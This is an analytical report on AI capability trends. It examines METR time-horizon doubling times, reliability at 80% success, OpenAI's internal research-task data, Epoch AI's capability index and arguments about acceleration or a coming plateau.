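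Nguyen and Fithian do not calculate a doubling time, and they say they do not challenge the exponential growth. They warn that difficulty need not keep rising in a straight line for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the upper limit of TH1.1. If tasks of 16 to 64 hours are about equally hard for AI, a model that masters the shortest will soon master the rest, and its horizon will seem to double twice very quickly. If difficulty instead rises unusually fast, steady progress will look like a slowdown. TH2 extends into this range, so its 3.6-month doubling time could partly reflect how difficulty rises among its long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting human time against difficulty whenever someone extends such a benchmark, which would reveal any new flat or steep stretch.

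### Reliability and very long tasks

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, some readers said the model had "broken" the graph. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus raised a different objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replying that this was true only at a 50% success rate, a low bar for software that people want to rely on. He argued that the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80%, and even more at 95%. He accepts that the 80% chart has the same general shape, so his objection is mainly about the length of the horizons. But he adds that there are no data for 95% or 99%, and no guarantee that those curves will keep rising.

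METR's tasks cannot supply those data. According to METR's note on limitations, measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths, more than TH1.1 has in total. Almost all of those tasks would also have to be free of errors. If mistakes in the instructions or scoring made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would succeed on only 98% of them, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero.

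Even the 80% horizon is less informative than it looks, because METR reads it off the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon. As a result, it can fall when a model improves. Take the invented model from earlier, with a 50% horizon of one hour, a β of 0.76 and an 80% horizon of 17 minutes. Suppose its successor is better at the longest tasks and no worse at any others. The best fit might then have a 50% horizon of 90 minutes and a β of 0.5. The 80% horizon on this flatter curve is 13 minutes, down from 17.

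Something like this may have happened with Claude Opus 4.5, whose 80% horizon was 27 minutes even though its 50% horizon set a record. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours. It is more likely that the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 was too flat than that the 80% horizon stood still until November 2025 and then grew ninefold within about half a year. Forecasts that start from a single model's 80% horizon inherit errors of this size.

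Kwa agrees with Marcus that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean people can hand over all shorter tasks to AI. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly where mistakes are hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work AI can take over. Even if a model needs human help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

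He has more confidence in the long-run slope. In January 2026 he still stood by the estimate that the horizon had doubled every six to seven months since 2019, and by the extrapolation that it would reach one working month around 2030. He thinks the exact horizon of any one model was never the main result, and that it makes little difference whether GPT-2's was half a second or three seconds. He was more worried about the newest models, for which METR lacked tasks longer than two hours.

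Longer tasks solve that problem only if people agree on what they should contain. METR tries to make its tasks equally fair to people and AI, but it usually chooses ones that models can't do yet and may manage within one or two years, which could favour the kinds of work at which AI is about to improve. The tasks are also self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do that person's job entirely alone. The tasks he describes can't settle this because they involve no back-and-forth with a person, and two sensible ways of extending them could lead to quite different doubling times.

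## Do other tasks and real work improve at the same rate?

The technical tasks in METR's chart are a small part of paid work. On most of the other benchmarks METR has examined, horizons grew about as fast, though some started far lower. The evidence from work inside AI companies is less clear. At OpenAI, success on research tasks of two to eight hours has risen about as fast as expected if horizons doubled every four months, but the 80% horizon seems to have grown much more slowly.

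### Nine benchmarks

In July 2025, METR estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks, from competition mathematics to self-driving. It mostly used scores that other people had published, so it had to adapt its method. Some of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, which lets a model guess. METR therefore added the chance of a lucky guess, c, to its curve:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ T)))

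On questions with four options, the chance of guessing correctly, c, is 0.25. A model then has a 62.5% chance of correctly answering a question whose length equals its time horizon, instead of 50%.

For many models METR had only one overall score, which isn't enough to work out both h and β. It therefore assumed a β of 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and looked for the h that reproduces the score. This shortcut can be badly wrong at high scores. If a model solves 90% of a benchmark made up entirely of one-hour tasks, its horizon is almost 13 hours with a β of 0.6, but only about three and a half with a β of 1.2. METR found that the shortcut gave OpenAI's o4-mini far too long a horizon on LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming benchmark where the true β is much higher than 0.6. On METR's own tasks, the shortcut usually came within 25% of the full method.

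The human times are also rougher. METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on one set of mathematics problems. For OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop computer tasks, METR divided the length of each demonstration by 72%, the share of tasks that people complete, so a two-minute demonstration counts as 2 minutes 46 seconds. METR calls the individual results fairly noisy and puts more weight on the overall pattern.

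In programming, competition mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and those horizons doubled every two to six months. The doubling time was about three months on practice problems for the AIME, an American mathematics contest. METR's tasks were in the middle of this group, so an unusual choice of tasks does not explain its four-month trend.

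Models were much worse at operating a computer. On OSWorld and on WebArena, which tests the use of websites, their horizons were roughly 50 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, or just under two years at four months each, which agrees with METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind. The OSWorld paper had traced 75% of the failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, though METR doubts that poor tools also explain the low scores on WebArena.

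Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* uses OSWorld to explain why so many short tasks still need people. OSWorld's tasks take people a median of 112 seconds, yet the best systems at the time completed only a little over 40% of them. The same systems could find information in texts that would take most people days to read. Because performance varies this much between tasks, a one-hour horizon on METR's chart doesn't mean that AI can take over every ten-minute job.

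Self-driving improved far more slowly. Tesla's driving software improved at about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months, which is slower than even the 12-month assumption. METR used a different method for driving because it has a natural measure, the average time between failures. The comparison with the other benchmarks is therefore loose, but the slow growth shows that a four-month doubling time does not apply to AI in general.

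Time horizons are meaningless for some tasks. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline would put its 50% horizon at more than 1,000 minutes of video. That figure overstates what the model could do, because answering a question about a long video often takes no more steps than answering one about a short video. Price can be an equally poor guide to difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, the success of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relation to what the client paid.

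METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but it didn't choose the domains at random. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on with reinforcement learning. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, rely on skills that barely appear in the nine benchmarks. METR also had few domains where AI's time horizon was short, so it could not tell whether AI would catch up in those domains or stagnate. Any forecast of when AI could do a whole job depends on the skill that improves last.

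### Where models have had less practice

If reinforcement learning drives the recent growth, progress should be slower on work that developers have not trained for. Epoch AI found a hint of this. Three of its capability measures, mostly covering programming and mathematics, showed an acceleration, but WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, did not.

WeirdML also tests programming, and a program can score the results, so the subject alone can't explain the difference. It differs in giving models no access to external tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working that way. This suggests that much of the faster progress comes from practice at particular kinds of work, especially work with tools, rather than from equal improvement at everything. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed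 a modest acceleration.

Judgement, such as choosing what to research next, is hard to train in this way. Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require judgement in METR's November 2026 report, and Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

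Models have improved at designing evaluations. A year earlier their work was "clearly below the bar", while the work of newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is what METR calls "borderline above the bar". These grades can't be turned into a doubling time because they have no unit that can double. To measure a time horizon, METR would need judgement tasks of many lengths and people to grade the attempts. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

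Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports a similar weakness at OpenAI, where some researchers said that AI agents lack "research taste" and produce low-quality work that people must review closely before using it at scale. But one had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

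### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's own data come closer to real work than any benchmark, because they cover tasks that researchers gave to coding agents as part of their jobs. OpenAI described its method in September 2026. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to do them. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

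OpenAI reported in its November update that agents succeeded on their own more often in October than in March. Their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

These numbers give a rough doubling time without curve fitting. In March, agents succeeded 23% of the time on tasks of two to four hours. By October, they succeeded 35% of the time on tasks twice as long. The task length at which they succeed 23% of the time must therefore have more than doubled in seven months.

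METR's curve allows a closer comparison with the three doubling times. Take 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes as typical lengths for the two groups. The March results then fit a β of 0.69. If β stays the same and only the horizon grows, the success rates in October should be:

| | Tasks of 2 to 4 hours | Tasks of 4 to 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| March, reported | 23% | 13% |
| October, 12-month doubling | 31% | 18% |
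| October, 7-month doubling | 37% | 23% |
| October, 4-month doubling | 50% | 33% |
| October, reported | 46% | 35% |

The reported rates are close to what a four-month doubling time predicts. This is useful support for METR's recent trend because none of the tasks, scoring or estimates of human time came from METR.

The main reason for doubt is that the tasks changed. METR gives every model the same set, whereas OpenAI's researchers chose different tasks in October than in March. Infobae reports OpenAI's own warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement. The effect can be large because success varies so much between kinds of work. OpenAI published some of the rates below, and the Russian technology site iXBT adds those for technical questions and for building environments in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских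 задач* (2026):

| Kind of task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

The rates for the broader categories in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* differ less, at 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The lowest rate of all is for a programming task, even though benchmark scores have risen fastest in programming.

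A change in the mix of tasks could raise the overall success rate even if agents haven't improved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents solve 60% of long monitoring tasks and 10% of long coding tasks in both March and October. If monitoring makes up 6% of the long tasks in March and coding the rest, the overall success rate is 13%. If each makes up half in October, the rate is 35%.

The mix of real work shifted somewhat toward the two kinds with the highest success rates, technical help and monitoring runs. According to OpenAI's September report, researchers used agents notably more for both from January to August. But the report also found that researchers were delegating more high-level and long tasks, which may well be harder than the earlier ones.

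A shift as extreme as the one in the example seems unlikely, but a smaller one could also change the conclusion. For the true doubling time to be seven months, the changed mix would have to account for 9 of the 23 percentage points gained on the shorter tasks and 12 of the 22 gained on the longer ones. For it to be 12 months, the mix would have to account for 15 and 17 points, respectively. OpenAI's data are therefore fairly clear evidence against 12 months but only weak evidence against seven.

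Human help could distort the trend too. In the six months before the September report, researchers stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. By mid-October, according to iXBT, over two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, which leaves less time to watch each one. Agents now complete some tasks alone that they might also have completed alone in March if nobody had intervened.

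The classifier can also make mistakes. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished sometimes contains errors that take people a lot of effort to correct. If the classifier missed such errors equally often in both months, the success rates would be too high but the growth roughly right. The growth would be exaggerated if newer agents made harder-to-spot errors.

### The same work at 80% reliability

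In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam draws a much less favourable conclusion from the companies' data. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published similar data when it released its Gemini Argon model. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Google's data cover only one period, so his claim about growth is based only on OpenAI's data.

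His result and the four-month trend can both be right, because success may grow quickly on long tasks and slowly on short ones. One can see this by drawing METR's curve through the two success rates for March and again through the two for October, this time allowing β to change:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2 hours 50 minutes | 14 hours | 3 months |
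| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same four numbers from OpenAI thus give a doubling time of either three or 19 months, depending on the required success rate. The two differ because the October curve is flatter, with a β of 0.46 instead of 0.69. Success on tasks of four to eight hours nearly tripled, but the curves imply that success on a 13-minute task rose only from 80% to 83%.

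The estimates in the bottom row are unreliable. Two points always determine such a curve, so the fit can't be checked, and 13 minutes is far below the range of two to eight hours. If agents had solved 32% of the longer tasks in October rather than 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes and its doubling time six months, while the 50% horizon would barely change. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is a coincidence, because his figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools.

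That adjustment matters more for the 80% horizon than for the 50% horizon. If 15% of requests are impossible to fulfil as written, an agent has to solve 59% of the others to succeed on half of all requests, and 94% of the others to succeed on 80%. Naam tested how much his assumptions about such requests change the result and says his overall conclusions hold.

The difference in level is easier to explain than the difference in growth. At 50% success, GPT-6 Astra's reported 40 hours on METR's tasks is 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes estimated here for OpenAI. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs have goals that a program can't check. AI performed much worse when METR had people assess the quality of its work as a whole.

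METR measures tasks by how long they take newcomers. This could by itself explain much of the gap, but only if OpenAI's time estimates are for people who know its systems. Naam accepts that METR and several forecasters expected a gap of up to about tenfold, by his account, but he thinks the gaps he finds at 80% success are far too large to dismiss. OpenAI agrees that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original ones. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that people disagree about what the difference means.

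The doubling time depends less on the size of the gap than on whether the gap is growing. A four-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.4 in seven months. By the estimates above, OpenAI's 50% horizon grew 2.6 times and its 80% horizon only 1.3 times. At a four-month doubling time, the gap would therefore have widened by less than a third at 50% success, but by a factor of 2.6 at 80%. This makes Naam's argument strongest for work that companies want to hand over without close supervision, and much weaker as evidence that the growth on METR's chart is an illusion. OpenAI could test both claims by giving each new model the same sample of old requests, including short ones, and having people who know the work grade the results.

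## Has progress sped up for good, or did it take one step?

A doubling time that has gone from seven months to four may have dropped once, or it may still be dropping. The evidence favours one change of pace in 2024 and fairly steady progress since. It's less clear what caused the change, or how much of it comes from the scales used to measure capability rather than from the models.

On METR's logarithmic chart, a single drop in the doubling time would appear as two straight lines that meet at a bend, while a doubling time that kept shrinking would make the line curve upward.

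The difference matters for forecasts. Starting from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, a constant seven-month doubling time gives about 430 hours two years later, and a constant four-month doubling time gives 2,560. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches about 17,000 hours. That pattern would fit infinitely many doublings into 40 months, so it would have to end before then.

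### A bend in 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two joined straight lines to 17 record scores on the ECI from December 2021 to December 2025. Of the 5,000 dates tried for the join, 8 April 2024 gave the smallest error. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date (90% interval 6 to 11) and by 15.5 points a year after it (13 to 18). The date is much less certain and could lie anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024.

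Two joined lines always fit the data at least as well as one, because they can bend to follow noise. Epoch AI therefore compared them using AIC and BIC, two standard scores that penalise each extra parameter. Across 2,000 resampled versions of the data, the joined lines scored better than the single line 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% on BIC.

But the comparison did not include a smooth curve. If progress had sped up gradually since 2021, two joined lines would probably also have fit the data better than one straight line. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes looking for a single break as a simplification and says real accelerations might be more continuous.

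### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared a wider range of shapes:

| Curve | Assumption about the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| One straight line | It never changes |
| Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own starting level and pace |
| A line with at most one bend | It changes once or not at all |
| A line with a logarithmic term | It rises, but more and more slowly |
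| Quadratic | It rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | It rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | It rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | It rises so fast that capability becomes infinite at a finite date |

The researchers fitted these curves to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index they made from several mathematics benchmarks, and another they made from WeirdML. An exponential curve for the logarithm of the horizon means that the horizon's doubling time keeps shrinking.

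A flexible curve can follow past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a given date and measured the curve's error on models from the following six months. It then added the next model and repeated the test. For the ECI, the first predictions started from June 2024. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, for example by filling in a value for every day, so that a burst of small releases would not look like faster progress. The main conclusions stayed the same.

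Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall on the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A single line predicted best on WeirdML, perhaps because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on the benchmark's conditions, which include a limit of five attempts per problem.

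The study leaves open whether progress sped up once or is still accelerating. On each of the three measures that sped up, several of the steepening curves also predicted well, and Epoch AI says it cannot determine a precise growth rate.

### A jump and a steeper slope

Newer scores help distinguish a lasting speed-up from a single step. Epoch AI fitted separate lines to record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models, using data from 1 September 2026. The slope was 14 points a year for the reasoning models and 6 points a year for the non-reasoning models.

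When the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the other line was at 132.6. That jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old pace. If the old pace had continued after the jump, the record would have been about 148 in June 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, so the steeper slope accounts for far more of the gain than the jump does.

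There is little sign that the pace has continued to increase. From o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, the record rose 14.8 points a year. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, it rose 14.9 points a year. If the pace were growing by half every year, the second figure would be about 21.

This comparison depends on the starting model, though. If it starts from o1 in December 2024, the first rate falls to 11.5 points a year, and progress does seem to speed up. All 13 record scores are within 2.2 points of Epoch AI's line, but most of those from October 2025 to February 2026 are slightly below it and the three from March to June 2026 are slightly above, so a gentle upward curve would also fit.

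### Were reasoning models the cause?

The release of reasoning models doesn't quite fit the timing of the speed-up. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum post, points out that METR's faster trend began around February or March 2024. OpenAI didn't release o1-preview until September, and several models without this kind of reasoning are also on the faster trend.

The early date could partly be a side effect of the method, because joined lines can't represent a sudden jump. Epoch AI fitted two separate lines, and the reasoning line, extended backwards, crosses the other in early February 2024. So even if nothing had changed until September, a fit that requires the lines to meet would tend to put the bend months too early.

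Reasoning models are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because non-reasoning models also improved faster. On the ECI, their record rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024, then by 10 points in the less than 11 months to GPT-4.5. The slope of 6 points a year averages these two very different periods. GPT-4's score is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130, so the early stagnation may not be entirely real.

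### From index points to doublings

At the ECI's original ratio of about five points per doubling of METR's horizon, the doubling time in months is 60 divided by the number of points gained in a year. The last column uses a ratio of three points instead:

| Points a year | Where the pace comes from | Doubling time at 5 points per doubling | At 3 points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 | Record scores, April 2024 to December 2025 | 3.9 months | 2.3 months |
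| 14 | Reasoning models since September 2024 | 4.3 months | 2.6 months |
| 8.3 | Record scores before April 2024 | 7.2 months | 4.3 months |
| 6 | Non-reasoning models, 2023 to early 2025 | 10 months | 6 months |
| 5 | Hypothetical slowdown | 12 months | 7.2 months |

The five-point column gives doubling times very close to seven months before the bend and four months after it. The match is partly circular, because the ratio comes from comparing the ECI with METR's horizons. The ECI adds evidence that the change of pace extends beyond METR's tasks, but it cannot independently confirm a doubling time.

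The number of ECI points per doubling of the horizon also seems to have fallen. Between GPT-4 and o1, the ECI rose by 16.5 points while the horizon went from 4 minutes to 40, or about five points per doubling. Between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, the ECI rose by 12.3 points while the horizon went from 40 minutes to about 12 hours, or about three points per doubling. Given METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, the later figure could be from two to four. Models with equal ECI scores can also have different horizons. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both score 150, but on TH1.1 GPT-5's horizon is about three and a half hours and Claude Opus 4.5's is more than five.

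Progress on the ECI would have to slow from 14 points a year to 5 at the old ratio, or to 3 at the newer one, for the horizon to double only once a year. Even 5 points a year is slower than the average for non-reasoning models.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the new model represented about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's internal index. But outside estimates put it at about 161 on Epoch AI's index, close to the existing trend. Marcus cites a chart by Naam that also shows the model close to trend. Epoch AI's own September data contain no score for the model.

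Todd guessed that Anthropic's index contains more coding and other work with tools, while Epoch AI's depends more on difficult mathematics. A reader corrected him by pointing out that Naam had only converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale, so both results come from the same measurements.

The two results are compatible because Anthropic had been behind. Epoch AI gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 155, about two points below the trend for record scores at the time. A score of 161 in April would be one and a half points above the trend. Going from 155 to 161 is about five months of progress at the usual pace, but more than half of the unexpected gain is catching up with competitors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 16 days after Anthropic's announcement.

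The estimate of 161 is rough. Todd had heard that it was slightly too high. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's method, most of the benchmarks were also too easy for the model, which makes its score less certain.

Todd proposed watching whether the next big models would also beat the trend on the ECI. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above the trend and Claude Fable 5 was half a point above. No later model had set a new record by mid-August, and the two strongest July releases, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, were each about two points below the trend. The ECI therefore shows no clear second bend.

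METR's 50% time horizon, which Todd also suggested watching, does less to rule out a jump. He expected a horizon of around 40 hours if the jump on Anthropic's index was real, while doubling every four months from Claude Opus 4.6 would give about 17 hours. METR measured at least 16 hours, which fits both because it is at the upper limit of what the tasks could measure.

Todd thinks the jump on coding tasks, if it was real, most plausibly came from chance or an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it is about five times as large. Anthropic could not repeat such an increase every two months, so progress would return to its earlier pace. Todd thinks AI helped Anthropic's researchers too little to explain the jump.

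The acceleration could last if each doubling is easier than the one before. A model that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks might be able to do the same over several months. One of Todd's readers disagreed, pointing out that a junior developer who handles multi-week tasks well is not automatically ready to lead a very large project for years.

Todd also considered revenue, which he finds harder to game than benchmarks. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. But combined growth can speed up even if each company grows at a constant rate. Suppose one company earns 90 and triples its revenue every year, while another earns 10 and grows tenfold. Their total grows 3.7 times in the first year, 4.9 times in the second and 6.9 times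 in the third. Something similar happened as Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year, caught up with OpenAI, which had been growing three- to fourfold. Todd therefore wanted to see whether Anthropic could keep up its pace after catching up.

Newer evidence for acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. According to the website Globaia, METR drew on Anthropic's internal index in a November 2026 assessment and estimated that progress at the company had about doubled. METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's published one mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models. The public ECI could not show their effect until Anthropic released them.

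### Are the steps equal?

All these comparisons of pace assume that a step represents the same gain in ability at every point on the scale. Critics object that no scale of AI capability has equal steps, so an apparent acceleration may come from the scale rather than from faster progress.

Epoch AI's mathematics index uses the same kind of S-shaped curve as METR, but the chance of success depends on the gap between a model's ability and a question's difficulty. The ECI applies much the same curve to whole benchmarks. On any one question, going from 27% to 50% takes as much extra ability as going from 73% to 88%. These gains are equal because of the curve Epoch AI chose, not because anyone has measured them to be equal. If the upper part of the scale were stretched and the curve adjusted to match, the predicted scores would be exactly the same, but steady progress would look like acceleration.

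Time horizons are measured in hours, but equal increases in hours need not be equal increases in ability. The horizon rose from 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Measured in hours, that increase was larger than all the progress from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it was little more than one doubling. The logarithmic scale seems more sensible, but choosing it is a judgement rather than a measurement.

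A change in the tests could also have contributed to the bend. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared around 2024. Reasoning models are good at this kind of work, so adding such benchmarks to an index can make progress look faster.

METR's chart may have a similar problem, because long tasks can separate models more sharply than short ones. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 95% to 97%, its success rate on a task with 20 steps that must all succeed rises from 36% to 54%. Steady progress on single steps could therefore look like acceleration as models moved on from short tasks to long ones. If so, the ECI and METR's chart agree about 2024 partly because they share a distortion. WeirdML's steady line fits this explanation as well as Epoch AI's, because WeirdML is a single benchmark and did not gain new kinds of tests in 2024.

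The objection doesn't affect findings that depend only on the order of the models. No non-reasoning model beat o1-mini's score until GPT-4.5 came out, more than five months later. Stretching the scale doesn't change that lead, or the 16 days between Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 Pro, provided the estimate for Mythos Preview is about right. The steady pace of 14 points a year since 2024 is less certain, because on a different scale the pace could rise or fall.

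The doubling time of the horizon is also still useful if it is read as a measure of task length rather than intelligence. Forecasting when AI will complete month-long tasks requires a stable relation between task length and date, but doesn't require each doubling to be an equal gain in ability. If short tasks made progress before 2024 look too slow, the acceleration was smaller than it seems, but the four-month rate still describes the longer tasks relevant to such forecasts. Adding longer tasks of a new kind could change the measured rate again. Running old and new models on the same TH2 tasks would at least show whether the four-month rate holds on one fixed set.

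## What is the evidence that the current paradigm is reaching a plateau?

Neither METR's time horizons nor the ECI show a plateau so far. People who expect one mostly point to reasons progress would slow: technologies tend to improve along S-curves, pretraining yields less than it used to, reinforcement learning has used up its easiest gains, and longer horizons may come from using more computing power on every task. These causes can be at work before any chart shows a slowdown, but by early 2026 some of the arguments were specific enough to check against later results.

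### S-curves

Many technologies improve exponentially for a while and then level off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted this kind of curve to METR's data:

h(t) = C / (1 + e^(−k × (t − t₀)))

Here h is the horizon of a model released at time t, C is the ceiling and k sets the steepness. The turning point, t₀, is the date after which the horizon gains fewer and fewer minutes each month. METR had reported that such a fit puts the turning point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted the curve to 15 frontier models, up to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and found that the turning point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

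A curve of this kind reaches exactly half its ceiling at its turning point. GPT-5 came out two months after the turning point and had a horizon of a little over two hours on TH1, the task set used for the fit, so the ceiling can't be much higher than four hours.

METR's estimates soon passed that ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on TH1, though the interval included values below four hours. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours in spring 2026. That figure comes from TH1.1, which raised GPT-5's horizon by more than half, but raising the ceiling by the same proportion brings it to only about six hours.

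Ge and colleagues' fitting method helps explain the early turning point. They minimised squared errors in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithms of the horizons. In minutes, a 10% error in GPT-5's horizon counts about as much as estimating GPT-4's at 17 minutes instead of 4. The newest few models therefore determine most of the curve, and only three of the 15 came out after the turning point. On a logarithmic scale, the TH1 task set showed no slowdown. In January 2026, METR reported a doubling time of 109 days on TH1 for models since 2024, down from 143 days in the original study.

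Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two S-curves, one for the base model that comes out of pretraining and one for reasoning:

h(t) = γ₁ × b(t) × (1 + γ₂ × r(t))

Both b and r rise from 0 to 1, and r counts only for models that reason. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes. On this account, base models began to level off just as reasoning arrived, and rapid early gains from reasoning kept the total growing. The fitted turning points are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

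This version allowed for only a little more progress. It stays close to METR's long-run exponential until about 3 July 2026, when that exponential reaches roughly five hours. By then each S-curve has reached at least half its ceiling, so each can at most double again, and the horizon can at most quadruple, to about 20 hours. Before July, Claude Mythos Preview already had more than three times the predicted horizon, and the 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra on TH2 is about twice the 20-hour limit.

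METR's seven-month trend also gave five hours, so the 2026 measurements count against both forecasts and fit only a faster rate of doubling.

Ge and colleagues report that their two-part model has a smaller average error than METR's exponential, but they warn that the comparison isn't fair, and one of their own results shows why. They also tried the two-part model with exponentials in place of the S-curves. METR's curve is the special case of that version in which reasoning adds nothing, so the version's best fit should be at least as close to the data as METR's curve. Yet the version's typical error was 54 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's curve. They had fitted the two-part models to successes and failures on individual tasks, not to the horizons, so the errors reflect the fitting method as much as the shape of progress.

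Their stated aim was to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and that point holds even though their curves failed. An S-curve falls below the exponential it starts from by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. If the horizon is 40 hours today, a ceiling of 400 hours would put it 10% below the exponential, and a ceiling of 4,000 hours would put it 1% below. METR's intervals extend at least a factor of two in each direction, so its data can't distinguish these ceilings from each other or from no ceiling.

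The slowdown can then arrive quickly. For an S-curve that begins with a doubling time of four months:

| Share of the ceiling reached | Doubling time at that moment | Time since 10% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4 months | – |
| 25% | 5.3 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 13 months |
| 67% | 12 months | 17 months |
| 90% | 40 months | 25 months |

The doubling time would reach 12 months in the spring of 2028 with a ceiling of 400 hours, and about 14 months later with a ceiling of 4,000 hours. Smooth growth up to November 2026 is therefore weak evidence either for or against a plateau in 2028. Any reason to expect a ceiling near 400 hours has to come from knowing how developers improve their models.

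### Pretraining and the supply of text

Pretraining has always had diminishing returns. If each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of a model's remaining avoidable prediction errors, then out of 100 such errors, the first increase removes 20, the next 16 and the next about 13, though each step requires ten times as much compute as the one before. Capability can still grow steadily if developers keep multiplying compute at the same rate, which depends on chips, power and money.

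The supply of text also limits training. The compute for a training run is roughly proportional to the size of the model times the amount of text, so a developer that expands both equally needs twice as much text for every fourfold increase in compute. *METR Time Horizons* cites an estimate that compute has historically grown three- to fourfold a year. At that rate, the demand for text would nearly double every year, while the supply of good text written by people grows much more slowly.

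Developers can replace poor text with better text, for example by paying mathematicians to write out every step of a proof. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that developers spend billions of dollars on human-made data. But they can replace each piece of poor text only once, so sceptics see this as another gain that can't be repeated.

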